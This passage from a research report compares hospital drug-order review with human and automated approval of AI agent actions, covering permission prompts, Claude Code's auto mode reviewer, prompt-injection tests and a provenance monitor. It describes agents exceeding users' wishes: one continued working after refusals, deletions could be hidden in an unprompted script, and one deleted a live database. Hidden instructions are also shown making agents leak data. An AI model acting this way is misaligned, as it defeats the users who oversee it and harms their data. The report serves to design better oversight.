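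These experiments can't establish that people are more alert when bad requests are common, because they differ in too many other ways. Yan described each action in plain language. Hossain's volunteers knew that approving or denying actions was their whole task, whereas Anthropic's testers had coding to do. It's still striking that lay people in a simulation refused a lounge pass about two thirds of the time, while paid testers approved most of the commands that could have done serious damage.

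Hossain and colleagues warn that their volunteers may have behaved differently if violations had been rare. The volunteers with the fullest information reviewed actions more carefully, but they typically took 33 seconds per decision and refused 14 percent of legitimate actions. At those rates, a user with 100 prompts a day would spend 55 minutes on them and refuse about 14 legitimate actions.

### Rules that users write in advance

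If people approve too much in the moment, it might help to let them decide beforehand. Yan tested this with 113 participants in three groups. One group approved or denied every action. In another, an AI model allowed 8 of the 18 actions and passed the other 10, including all 7 cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group chose a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four types of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

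| | Approve every action | Automated review, then ask | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach stopped | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The participants with their own rules stopped the least overreach. After adjustment, their rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that approved every action, with a plausible range of 8 to 32. The difference from the automated review group was less certain. Yan added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

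Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to a permission prompt. Of the 245 overreaching actions in this group, 148 went ahead. Participants had approved 133 of these at a prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The 67 percent approval rate is probably somewhat inflated, because the participants most opposed to an action could have chosen "never", leaving more willing people to answer the prompts. But the share of overreach stopped was still the lowest of the three groups, even though it includes the actions blocked by "never" rules.

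Some of the overreach was also fairly harmless. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would welcome. Excluding that call, participants approved 32 percent of overreach when they saw every action, 40 percent after automated review, and 61 percent under their own rules, so the pattern holds whether or not the call counts as a mistake.

It isn't clear why people approved more under their own rules. They may have felt protected because they had set the rules, or taken the prompt as a sign that the system was working as they had asked. Before the simulation, participants had also said which actions an assistant should never take. When they later got a permission prompt for overreach they had ruled out, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases.

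The few "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions without giving anyone a chance to reconsider, but they also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required. None of the tasks required reading private information, so a "never" rule for it would have stopped all the overreach of that type without blocking any required action. Still, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", understandably, since they couldn't have known when they wrote their rules that the tasks wouldn't need this information.

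### How practitioners say they decide

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve them by default.

About 77 percent of the practitioners said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 percent said they do so when a request is unexpected. The practitioners are more willing to approve an action that only reads data or stays within a limited area. A third admitted becoming less careful over time. One interviewee said that with a deadline three hours away, they would not read anything.

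In Anthropic's experiment, 86 percent of the testers approved the dangerous command, even though it was both risky and unexpected, and the surveyed practitioners say they give such actions extra attention. The practitioners aren't the same people as the testers, and they may take more care with their own work. But they were volunteers describing their own habits, and many of them probably read less closely than they think.

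Expertise may not stop a reviewer from deferring to an agent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code. For certain decisions, the researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour. The analysts chose that option 86 percent of the time, when they should have chosen it about half the time at most if the agent had no influence. These decisions had more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent was not necessarily a mistake, but the result suggests that experts often adopt an agent's choice when they could defend another.

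Salerno and colleagues conclude that software that learns from past decisions should ask the user before turning repeated approvals into a rule. A user who approves the same kind of request 20 times may want it to run automatically, or may just be tired or in a hurry.

### Which hospital findings recur

In both settings, reviewers let through faulty work that had been prepared for them. The physicians who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, even though reviewing them was their only task. Anthropic's testers missed more, but they also had other work and no reason to expect an error.

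Reviewers in both settings also seem to catch less as they review more. The pharmacists in north-west England found errors at a 40 percent lower rate on their busiest days, and Anthropic's testers stopped fewer commands after 50 prompts. The two results come from very different kinds of work, which makes it more likely that volume weakens review.

People's sense of control is an equally poor guide to whether they stop dangerous actions. Attending physicians all rated the quality of care highly when they joined ward rounds, although the measured benefit of their joining was uncertain. Yan's participants reported feeling highly in control in all three groups, including the one that stopped the least overreach.

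In Yan's experiment, automated review cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10, 7 of which concerned overreach, but participants stopped no more overreach than the group that saw all 18. They should have paid more attention to the remaining prompts if these worked like reminders in the New York clinics, where clinicians who got fewer per visit were more likely to accept each one. The whole session took about 11 minutes, so participants may not have had time to tire of the prompts. Removing prompts could still help someone who has been answering them for months.

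Agent research also has no clear equivalent of the finding that clinicians at one hospital overrode serious overdose warnings far less often than minor interaction warnings. Practitioners say they are similarly selective, but Anthropic's testers approved most of the commands, all of which were clearly dangerous. The wording could explain this, because an overdose warning states what is wrong with the order, while the testers had to recognise the danger themselves.

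No one has shown that users at a permission prompt can match the hospital pharmacists who intercepted thousands of prescribing errors. The pharmacists were checking someone else's work as part of their job, whereas a user at a prompt has usually been interrupted in their own work and wants to get back to it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An agent's user can face far more decisions than a clinician. Clinicians in the New York study typically got more than 4,000 reminders a year, while a user who answers 100 permission prompts on each of 220 working days would answer 22,000. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the agents employees used interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. An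 AI company probably uses agents more than most companies do, but hospitals could never have generated orders at that rate, because a clinician had to decide on each one.

Clinicians and agent users also know different things about what they review. A physician who signs an order has usually examined the patient, and a pharmacist can compare the order with the patient's record. A user knows what they want from the agent but may not know what it has done so far. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so the user can't see the problem unless they know how the agent made the file.

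In that example, the agent copied the data because someone had hidden instructions in a supplier's note. Hospital errors are usually accidents, and many look odd to trained staff, like a dose of 39 pills, but an attacker can choose an action that looks normal. *Are You Sure?* (2026), an experiment with 303 people, found that many were susceptible to deception through an agent. The hospital studies offer little help in estimating how often reviewers catch deliberate deception.

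A refusal may also fail to stop the action. People get around checkpoints too, as when some physicians in Seoul dropped an order after an alert and placed it again within 48 hours. But an agent can try a different command within seconds, and that command may not trigger a prompt. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that after they had refused several requests from a coding agent, it stopped asking and carried on with the work. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still complying with the refusals.

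When a user refuses a command, the agent may look for another way to do the task, which is often what the user wants. If the user refuses to let it delete seven years of customer records, the agent might suggest archiving them instead. But it might also put the same deletion in a Python script, which would run without a prompt if the user had allowed Python. Anthropic's experiment counted only whether testers refused one command, so even the 13.6 percent may overstate how much harm refusals would prevent. After a refusal, the software should ask whether the user objects to that command or to its result. If they object to the result, it should block every later command that would produce it.

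## Can software decide which actions a person needs to see?

People who check every action miss many of the bad ones, so it makes sense to let software approve the routine actions and send reviewers only the doubtful ones. Many hospital pharmacies and coding agents now work this way. The software can make most of the decisions reviewers used to make, but there is much less evidence about the mistakes among the actions it approves.

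### Drug orders that no pharmacist reads

With automatic verification, software checks a signed drug order against a set of rules and can release it without a pharmacist's review. The share of American hospitals using it rose from 51.6 percent in 2016 to 73.4 percent in 2023, according to a pharmacists' society's figures cited in Becker's Hospital Review's *A ‘catch-22’ in hospital drug autoverification*. Many of them probably use it narrowly, because the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, doesn't allow them to release selected drugs automatically as a blanket practice. Its *Medication Dispensing* guidance makes exceptions for urgent orders and for cases where one practitioner orders, prepares and gives the drug.

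*Analysis of Auto-Verified Medication Orders* (Babcock and Nelson) lists Vanderbilt University Medical Center's rules for releasing orders automatically. The software always releases contrast agents for scans, unchanged dialysis orders, infant formula, and some items stocked in the emergency and recovery areas. On adult and psychiatric wards, it never releases most antibiotics or any order with a high-importance warning.

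In September 2021, alerts stopped automatic release at Vanderbilt 401 times, and allergy alerts caused 187 of those stops. Clinicians at the Alabama hospital overrode nearly 99 percent of their allergy alerts. If Vanderbilt's allergy alerts were similar, almost half of the stops came from a type of warning that is usually wrong. Software that uses alerts to choose which orders a pharmacist reviews also sends the pharmacist the false alerts.

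The pharmacists' society describes a "catch-22" in which regulators lack the evidence to accept wider use of the software, but hospitals can't gather that evidence without using it more widely. Mayo Clinic got around this by running release rules in the background while pharmacists, who could not see the rules' output, reviewed every order as usual. *Design and evaluation of an electronic prospective medication order review system*, by Ojha, Anderson and colleagues, reports the results for 13,404 orders of ten common drugs in April 2022.

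| | Approved as written | Changed or stopped during review |
|---|---|---|
| Rules would release the order | 7,388 | 105 |
| Rules would hold it for a pharmacist | 5,745 | 166 |

The rules would have released 56 percent of the orders without a pharmacist's review, including 105 of the 271 that somebody changed or stopped. Releasing the same share at random would have let through about 152 of those 271, so the rules were better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

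The researchers found no change to the 105 orders that suggested a significant safety problem. The most common change was to the schedule, such as moving a stomach-acid drug to before meals. In 19 cases there were two copies of an order, and the rules would have released one while the pharmacist kept the other. However, the researchers judged the rules against the pharmacists' decisions, and pharmacists spent four seconds or less reviewing a quarter of the orders they approved. If a pharmacist and the rules both missed an error, the study would count the order as a correct release.

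Software can also rank cases for review instead of releasing them. *A machine learning-based clinical predictive tool to identify patients at high risk* (Abdo, Gallay and colleagues, 2024) describes a French hospital tool that ranks newly admitted patients by their risk of a medication error, so pharmacists can start with the riskiest patients when they compare the drugs taken at home with the hospital's orders. Low-ranked patients can still be reviewed if there is time, but if the pharmacists never reach the bottom of the list, ranking has the same effect on the patients there as automatic release.

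### The 4 percent at a children's hospital in Shanghai

*Establishment and application of China's first pediatric rational medication intelligent decision system* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sorts every prescription at a children's hospital into seven levels. Prescriptions at levels 1 to 5 pass after a brief notice to the doctor. At level 6, which includes doses outside the usual range but below the maximum, the doctor must give a reason and a pharmacist decides whether the prescription passes. At level 7, which includes doses above the maximum, the software blocks the prescription until the doctor changes it.

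The software takes each child's condition into account. In one example, a doctor prescribed the usual dose of an allergy drug for a five-year-old. The software calculated from the latest blood test that the child's kidneys were working poorly, held the prescription, and recommended half the dose, once a day instead of twice.

More than 7,000 prescriptions a month, about 4 percent of the total, now go to a pharmacist at level 6. The share fell quickly at first, then settled at around 3.7 percent in mid-2023. Wu and colleagues treat this as a sign that the system works. Doctors may well have learned to prescribe within the limits, but pharmacists also kept updating the rules, and loosening a rule would lower the share too.

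Under either explanation, we don't know how many mistakes are among the other 96 percent. Pharmacists review past prescriptions to improve the rules, but the study doesn't report how many harmful ones passed, and it has no data on false alerts. Before a new rule went live, the hospital tested it on a simulated patient with varying age, weight and illness, and accepted it if it ran without problems. This test can show that a rule works as written, but not that its dose limit is right. For that, the hospital relied on two senior pharmacists approving each entry.

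### When silence looks like approval

Zavaleta-Monestel, Mora-Jiménez and Arguedas-Chacón (2026), in *When Silence Signals Safety*, object that staff may assume an order is correct if it triggers no alert. The more reliable the software seems, the less they question it. Its accuracy may also decline unnoticed as drugs, patients and prescribing habits change. Their article is an editorial and presents no data of its own, but an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai provides a good example.

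Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied 2.56 million prescriptions from 2024. The software flagged 4.84 percent of them. From January to March, it flagged two to four wrong doses of a steroid nasal spray each month. Pharmacists revised the spray's dose rule for children aged 3 to 11 in April, and in May the software flagged 3,022 wrong doses of it.

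Doctors are unlikely to have changed their prescribing that suddenly, so thousands of these doses had probably been going through without an alert. Over the year, 85 percent of the flagged spray prescriptions did not go out. This suggests many doctors accepted the correction, though some may have found it easier to change the dose than to argue. The study doesn't show whether the earlier doses harmed any children.

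The same hospital also sends a prescription to an online pharmacist when a doctor gives a reason for keeping it despite a warning. If the pharmacist doesn't respond within 30 seconds, the software issues the prescription. This happened with 295 of the 1,384 prescriptions sent to a pharmacist, or about one in five. American hospitals can't treat a physician's missed deadline as a signature, and the same rule would be sensible for the pharmacist's review. At the least, the record should show "no response" so that people don't assume a pharmacist approved.

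Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues propose that hospitals name someone responsible for the software, set limits on how far its performance may drift, and decide in advance when to intervene. These steps are sensible, but a limit based on the number of alerts would not have exposed the nasal spray problem, because that number was low and steady. Finding the problem required someone to look at prescriptions the software had passed.

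*Evaluation of the implementation effect of pre-audit of inpatient medical orders* describes a Chinese hospital system in which a dispensing pharmacist checks every order before it leaves the pharmacy, including those the software let through. This addresses the objection directly but gives up much of the time the software could save.

Reviewing a random sample would take less work. The 3,022 spray prescriptions were about 1.4 percent of an average month's total at the Shanghai hospital. A pharmacist who read 200 prescriptions chosen at random would have found about three of them on average, and would have had a 94 percent chance of finding at least one. If an error occurs once in 10,000 prescriptions, a sample of that size would have only a 2 percent chance of including it. Sampling is therefore a good way to find a broken rule that affects many prescriptions, but it would usually miss rare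 dangers.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic designed auto mode to sort actions in stages, so that the automated reviewer spends time only on those that could do damage.

Read-only tools on a fixed list run without review, and so do edits to files inside the project. The software also follows the user's narrow rules, such as one that allows a code formatter. But it ignores broad rules, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.

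Everything else goes to a fast filter, an AI model that answers only yes or no and has instructions to block if in doubt. If the filter doesn't flag the action, the action runs. If it does, the model reviews the same material again and reasons through the case before deciding. This second step can clear a flagged action, but it doesn't check the actions that the filter let through.

The reviewer has more than twenty rules about what to block, including destroying data, weakening security and sending information outside the company. It also checks what the user authorised, and anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user agrees to it. The reviewer is supposed to judge an action by its effect, so if the agent puts a deletion in a script and runs the script, the reviewer should check the deletion.

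The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might bias its decision. It also doesn't receive the results of earlier commands, because a web page or file could contain instructions planted by an attacker. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

Without seeing results, the reviewer can't tell whether an agent that cancels a particular job looked up the job's number or made it up. In the database example, the reviewer would see the command with the seven-year cut-off, but not that an earlier search had matched 40,000 records. When Anthropic also gave the reviewer the agent's text and the results, the reviewer did worse at recognising actions that went too far. When it saw only the commands, it missed fewer of these actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

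After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to work around the block. If it is refused three times in a row or twenty times in a session, and no user is present to ask, the software ends the session. Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the reviewer should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

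### Fewer false stops, more misses

Anthropic measured false stops on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and misses on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The table also shows the results to expect if there were 10 such actions for every 10,000 harmless ones.

| | Fast filter alone | Filter, then reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| False-stop rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
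| Stops per 10,000 harmless actions | 850 | 40 |
| Share of overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed, out of 10 overreaching actions | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Share of stops that are right | About 1 in 92 | About 1 in 6 |

In this example, the second step removes 810 false stops and lets through one more overreaching action. A false stop usually only makes the agent retry, but the software calls the user after twenty refusals. An agent doing nothing wrong would reach that limit after about 235 actions with the filter alone and about 5,000 with both steps, so the second step also reduces false alarms for the user.

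The tradeoff would be different for an action such as deleting a live database, where a single miss could do more harm than 810 retries. For such actions, a builder could skip the reasoning step and send whatever the filter flags straight to a person.

Most of the misses come from the second step. Of the overreaching actions, the filter missed 6.6 percent, and the reasoning step cleared another 10 percent that the filter had flagged. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not asked the agent to overwrite the code's shared history.

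The seven-year deletion could pass review in the same way. The user asked the agent to clear out old records, so the reviewer might accept that as consent and overlook that the user never chose the cut-off.

The 17 percent miss rate is about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The cases also leave out any overreach that nobody noticed, because they came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. On 1,000 invented attempts to leak data, the second step raised the miss rate from 1.8 to 5.7 percent.

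Later tests found lower miss rates. The reviewer missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers. Apollo Research, a safety company, also tested it with synthetic attacks. Anthropic reports that the miss rate in those tests fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic gave the reviewer more information, such as whether a code repository was public. The three tests used different actions, so the figures don't show a steady improvement from 17 to 7 percent.

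In the real sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, serious unrequested harm was also rarer with auto mode (2.4 percent) than with manual approval (6.3 percent). But we can't calculate auto mode's risk per session from the 2.4 percent without knowing what share of all sessions the system flagged.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review. In July 2026, a company hired by Anthropic tested both products on 72 scenarios that contained planted instructions meant to hijack the agent, running each scenario ten times. The attacks succeeded 5.83 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, and 19.03 percent of the time when the model had full access. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode.

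Claude's result was better, but it is weak evidence for auto mode's effect because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time even without it. Codex's success rate fell by about two thirds with Auto-review, which is clearer evidence that an automated reviewer can help. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since the test. The test also didn't cover agents that go too far without an attacker's help, the main problem auto mode's designers had in mind.

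Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Reviewing the first batch

A builder can also use graduated release, where people review everything at first and the software acts alone only after it has done well on a first batch. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* describes a hospital laboratory that did something similar before letting software release test results. Staff checked results by hand alongside the software and noticed it approving some electrolyte results that small voltage or water-quality problems had slightly distorted. The laboratory narrowed the software's approval limits before relying on them.

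Utah is trying graduated release with prescriptions. In January 2026 the state made an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. State and federal law don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the federal drug regulator has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

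In the first phase, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. Accounts differ on when this phase ends. Healthesystems says physicians review the first 250 patients, then retrospectively review every decision for the next 1,000. Fortune (2026) reports the company's account, in which physicians review 250 renewals in each category of drug and then a random 10 percent sample. If the first phase covers only 250 patients across about 190 drugs, many drugs would have only one or two reviewed cases, or none.

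Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. In 97 percent of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The AI referred the remaining 28 percent of requests to a physician, and physicians considered 31 percent of its clinical referrals overly cautious.

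The 91 percent figure is more informative, because getting a second opinion only when the first physician objects can't lower the approval rate. If second physicians had also reviewed the renewals that the first ones approved, they would probably have objected to some of them. Still, the first physicians questioned about one renewal in eleven, so they weren't approving them automatically.

These physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the physician might not have known to ask either. The state has started an independent review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, written about three months into the pilot, reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits yet.

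In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused, saying that a physician was reviewing every decision. That is a good reason to continue the first phase but not to move to the second, when the AI's renewals will no longer wait for a physician. The pilot was still in its first phase after about seven months. According to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026), Utah had pilots with several other companies by October, and two large health systems had signed on.

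If physicians found no serious errors in the first 250 renewals, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2 percent. An error that occurs once in 1,000 renewals has a 78 percent chance of not appearing in the first 250 and a 29 percent chance of not appearing in the first 1,250. A fixed number of reviewed cases can therefore justify release only if the builder has set an acceptable error rate and checked that the batch is large enough to detect it.

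Changes to the software raise a similar problem. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz says the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it has been too cautious. That could spare patients needless delays, but the tuned system would approve cases that the earlier version sent to a physician. Physicians should review a new batch of those cases before the AI approves them on its own.

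An agent's builder should count cases and disagreements separately for each type of action. Suppose a company wants its agent to archive inactive customer records without asking. The software could first silently record which cases it would release, as Mayo Clinic did, while an employee decides each case without seeing the software's decision. After several hundred cases with few disagreements and no serious ones, the agent could archive records without approval, while an employee still reads a random sample. The count should start again if the builder changes the agent's model or the release rule.

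Large deletions from a live database would probably never qualify. A company might do only a few a year, each with different tables and cut-offs, so it could not collect enough similar cases to learn how often the software gets them wrong.

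## Should an action wait for approval, or run and stay reversible?

When software can't safely approve an action on its own, the action can wait for a person's approval, run after a short delay, or run at once while someone can still reverse it. These arrangements differ mainly in what happens if nobody responds.

| Arrangement | If nobody responds | Closest hospital practice |
|---|---|---|
| Block until approved | The action never runs | The drug cabinet stays shut until a pharmacist verifies the order |
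| Hold briefly, then run unless someone cancels | The action runs | A Shanghai hospital issues a queried prescription if the pharmacist doesn't answer within 30 seconds |
| Run and keep an undo | The action stands, and the undo may expire | Staff can cancel an order, but not a dose the patient has already had |
| Run and review later | The action stands | Pharmacists in most Finnish hospitals check certain orders after the fact |

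A short hold suits mistakes that the user notices right away, such as an email to the wrong person. It doesn't help a user who is asleep or in a meeting. An undo option lasts longer, but someone still has to notice the error before the option expires. If a company permanently erases deleted records after 30 days and reads the agent's log once a quarter, it will discover many errors too late to reverse them.

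When actions wait for approval, requests queue up, and some may never get an answer. Cloudflare's developer guide, *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, includes an expense claim that waits up to seven days for approval. In the guide's examples, the software sends a reminder after four hours and escalates the request to a manager after 24. A request that runs out of time either goes to someone more senior or fails. If nobody can reverse the action, letting the request fail is usually safer.

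### A rule for when to ask

Asking for approval is worthwhile if

base rate × catch rate × harm > cost of attention + cost of delay

The left side is the harm that an average prompt prevents, counting only what remains after any undo. If restoring wrongly deleted data from a backup takes half an hour, the harm is half an hour's work, not the loss of the data.

Suppose 1 command in 1,000 is harmful. The table compares a catch rate of 14 percent, about what Anthropic's testers achieved, with one of 76 percent, which volunteers achieved when given the most information in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. It measures harm in hours of repair work.

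| Harm from one bad command | Time saved per prompt, 14% caught | Time saved per prompt, 76% caught |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 0.3 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| 20 hours | 10 seconds | 55 seconds |
| 100 hours | 50 seconds | 4.6 minutes |

In that experiment, volunteers typically took 16 seconds to answer an ordinary prompt and 33 seconds to answer one with the fullest information. Given those times, neither prompt is worthwhile when the harm is half an hour, and both are when it is 100 hours. When the harm is 20 hours, the fuller prompt saves more time than it takes, but the ordinary one does not. In that case, a builder should either improve the ordinary prompt or remove it.

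The catch rate would probably be lower in everyday work, where bad requests are much rarer. The volunteers also refused 14 percent of legitimate actions. If each needless refusal takes two minutes to sort out, that adds about 17 seconds to the average prompt and cancels nearly all of the benefit in the 20-hour case. Approval also causes delay whenever someone is waiting for the result.

Testers who had already answered many prompts caught fewer dangerous commands, so a prompt about a harmless action could take a few seconds to answer and also make people more likely to miss a dangerous action later. Nobody will know these quantities precisely, but a rough estimate is often enough to decide because the harm from an agent's actions ranges from a few seconds of rework to the loss of a business.

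### When waiting is the danger

In emergency departments, the harm from delay can outweigh every other factor in the rule. During surveys in 2006, the Joint Commission found that many departments did not have a pharmacist review orders before staff gave the drugs. The departments said that waiting for the review slowed their work, which could itself make care less safe. The commission then allowed pharmacists to review these orders afterwards, according to *Changes in requirement for ED medication order review*.

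Relias Media's *What surveyors want to see for review of med orders* reports that the Joint Commission let the prescriber decide which orders are urgent and told its surveyors to accept that judgment. The prescriber knows the patient's condition best, but is also the person the review would slow down. In its current guidance, the commission expects hospitals to check that staff use the exception only in urgent cases and not for convenience.

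That check seems necessary. Paterson, Manning and Schmidt (2022), in *Automated dispensing cabinet overrides*, examined drugs that staff in one paediatric emergency department took from the cabinet before a pharmacist had reviewed the order. The patient often did not need the drug immediately.

A hospital can also limit which drugs nurses can take through an override. American hospitals generally restrict overrides to urgent drugs, but Helsinki University Hospital had not yet set a limit when Shermock and colleagues described its system in 2023. A list of permitted drugs prevents some misuse, but it can't ensure that the nurse takes the right one. *Limit Use of ADC Overrides to Keep Patients Safe* (Taylor, 2023) describes a 2017 case in which a nurse used the override and typed "VE" to find the sedative Versed for a 75-year-old patient. The patient received the wrong drug, and a court later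 convicted the nurse of two felonies.

An emergency route should therefore skip the slow check and keep the fast ones. After an override in an American hospital, the nurse can still scan the drug's barcode at the bedside, and staff later match the withdrawal with a prescriber's order. A cabinet could also require more than two letters of the drug's name, which would take a second or two.

For an agent, the emergency list might include suspending a compromised account or pausing a suspicious payment, since a person can reverse both later. The builder should write the list in advance, because an agent that could declare any action urgent could avoid every checkpoint, and might do so simply because the task seemed pressing.

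### Standing orders and reminders

Waiting for approval can also do harm when nothing is urgent, because the approver may never act. Dexter, Perkins and colleagues (2004), in *Inpatient computer-based standing orders vs physician reminders*, tested this in a randomised trial of 3,777 patients on six wards of an American public teaching hospital. The order entry system identified patients eligible for influenza or pneumococcal vaccination. For one group, it showed the physician a reminder with a vaccine order during routine ordering, while for the other it sent an order directly to the nurse when the patient was about to go home.

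| Share of patients who received the vaccine | Reminder to physician | Standing order to nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 30% | 42% |
| Pneumococcal | 31% | 51% |

The standing orders led to one more influenza vaccination for about every eight eligible patients, and one more pneumococcal vaccination for every five. Some physicians may have had good reasons not to vaccinate, but those reasons seem unlikely to account for most of the 20-point gap in pneumococcal vaccination, because the software had already screened the patients in both groups. The groups also differed in who received the order and when, so removing the physician's approval may not explain the whole gap.

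The trial measured how many patients received a vaccine, which doesn't show whether each vaccination was the right choice. This matters because a mistake in an automatic rule can reach every patient the rule covers. *Lessons learned from implementation of an electronic decision support tool* (Malhotra, Martin-Blais and colleagues, 2024) describes a hospital tool that offered pneumococcal vaccination after an assessment on admission. Vaccination rates rose, but fewer than half of the patients studied received the correct vaccine.

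Standing orders are a good fit for the rule about when to ask for approval. The harm from one unsuitable vaccination is usually small, so requiring approval prevents little harm, while every patient who leaves unvaccinated loses some protection. Renewing a website's security certificate is a similar task for an agent. A renewal is unlikely to do damage, but if the approval request goes unanswered until the certificate expires, the site will stop working for visitors.

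### What an approval covers

A user can approve a single action, a plan or a whole workflow. In the database example, the action might be one command that archives 2,000 records. The plan might be to export the records, check the copy, archive the originals and report the result. The workflow might repeat the plan every month.

Approving several steps at once means fewer prompts, but the user has to agree to steps before their details are settled. In Cloudflare's guide, a developer can require approval just before one tool call, or require it once partway through a longer process and let the remaining steps run. The second arrangement works for an expense claim because the amount is fixed before the manager sees it. It would work badly for the monthly archive if the agent chose a new cut-off each time.

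A plan falls between the two, and users reject plans far more often than single commands. But approval of a plan shouldn't cover steps the agent adds later. The software could compare each command with the plan and request approval for any that the plan doesn't include.

Permissions also tend to grow. Wang and colleagues reviewed 21 agent products and observed that "always allow" clicks and session-wide approvals keep widening what an agent may do. They found no product with a principled way to narrow it again. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025, which they trace to settings that gave the agent write access to live systems during development work. A builder could let broad permissions expire when the task ends, so the user has to renew them deliberately.

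An approval should name the exact command, its details, the session and an expiry time, because software can run something other than what the user approved. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) found that this can happen even in a harmless task with no attacker. Cloudflare's software records the tool and its exact inputs before it pauses, so the approval applies to that call.

A command identical to the one a user approved may have a different effect by the time it runs. Suppose that on Monday a user approves a command to delete records older than seven years, and it matches 2,000 of them. On Tuesday, a colleague imports an old archive. On Wednesday, the same command matches 40,000 records, and the approval may still be valid. Before running the command, the software should therefore recheck the facts the user relied on, such as the number of records and the existence of a backup, and ask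 for approval again if they have changed.

Drug orders go out of date in the same way. Alberta's time limits on saved orders reduce the risk that a physician signs one based on old information, but an expiry time is only a rough substitute for checking whether anything has changed.

### When acceptable steps add up to a forbidden result

Even an exact and recent approval can be a mistake if the danger comes from earlier steps. In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, the request to send a file to the auditor looked harmless to a user who did not know that the agent had filled the file with data it was not supposed to send.

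The researchers gave four groups of 20 volunteers different amounts of information about the same kinds of request. Two groups saw identical facts, one as a log in time order and the other as a sentence that connected the relevant steps, for example that the attachment came from the raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. Nothing in the sentence marked this as a violation, so the volunteers still had to compare it with the user's restriction.

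| What the volunteer saw | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Typical decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Description and exact details | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, original restriction and full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Showing the exact details seems especially worthwhile, since it cut forbidden approvals by 12 percentage points and took only about 7 extra seconds. The benefit of rearranging the facts is less certain. After adjustment, volunteers who saw the consequence approved 8 points fewer forbidden actions than those who saw the log, but the plausible range is from 20 points fewer to 4 points more.

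The arrangement also made no difference when the violation depended on several steps. Each group approved 7 of 30 such requests. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files, and a small diagram might work better.

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records every file an AI agent reads or writes, and treats each new file as containing everything the agent used to make it. They then let the monitor block actions on its own in simulated tasks that contained hidden malicious instructions. Two small AI models carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs without the monitor, and in 6 and 7 with it. Each model also completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120 when the monitor was on.

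This is a large improvement, but the monitor depends on a complete record. When the researchers removed part of the record and had the monitor block whatever it couldn't trace, the agent completed only 77 percent of harmless tasks. They suggest sending the untraceable cases to a person, with a note of what is missing. That would be a reasonable use of the person's attention, since the software could handle the clear cases automatically.

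### Showing effects instead of commands

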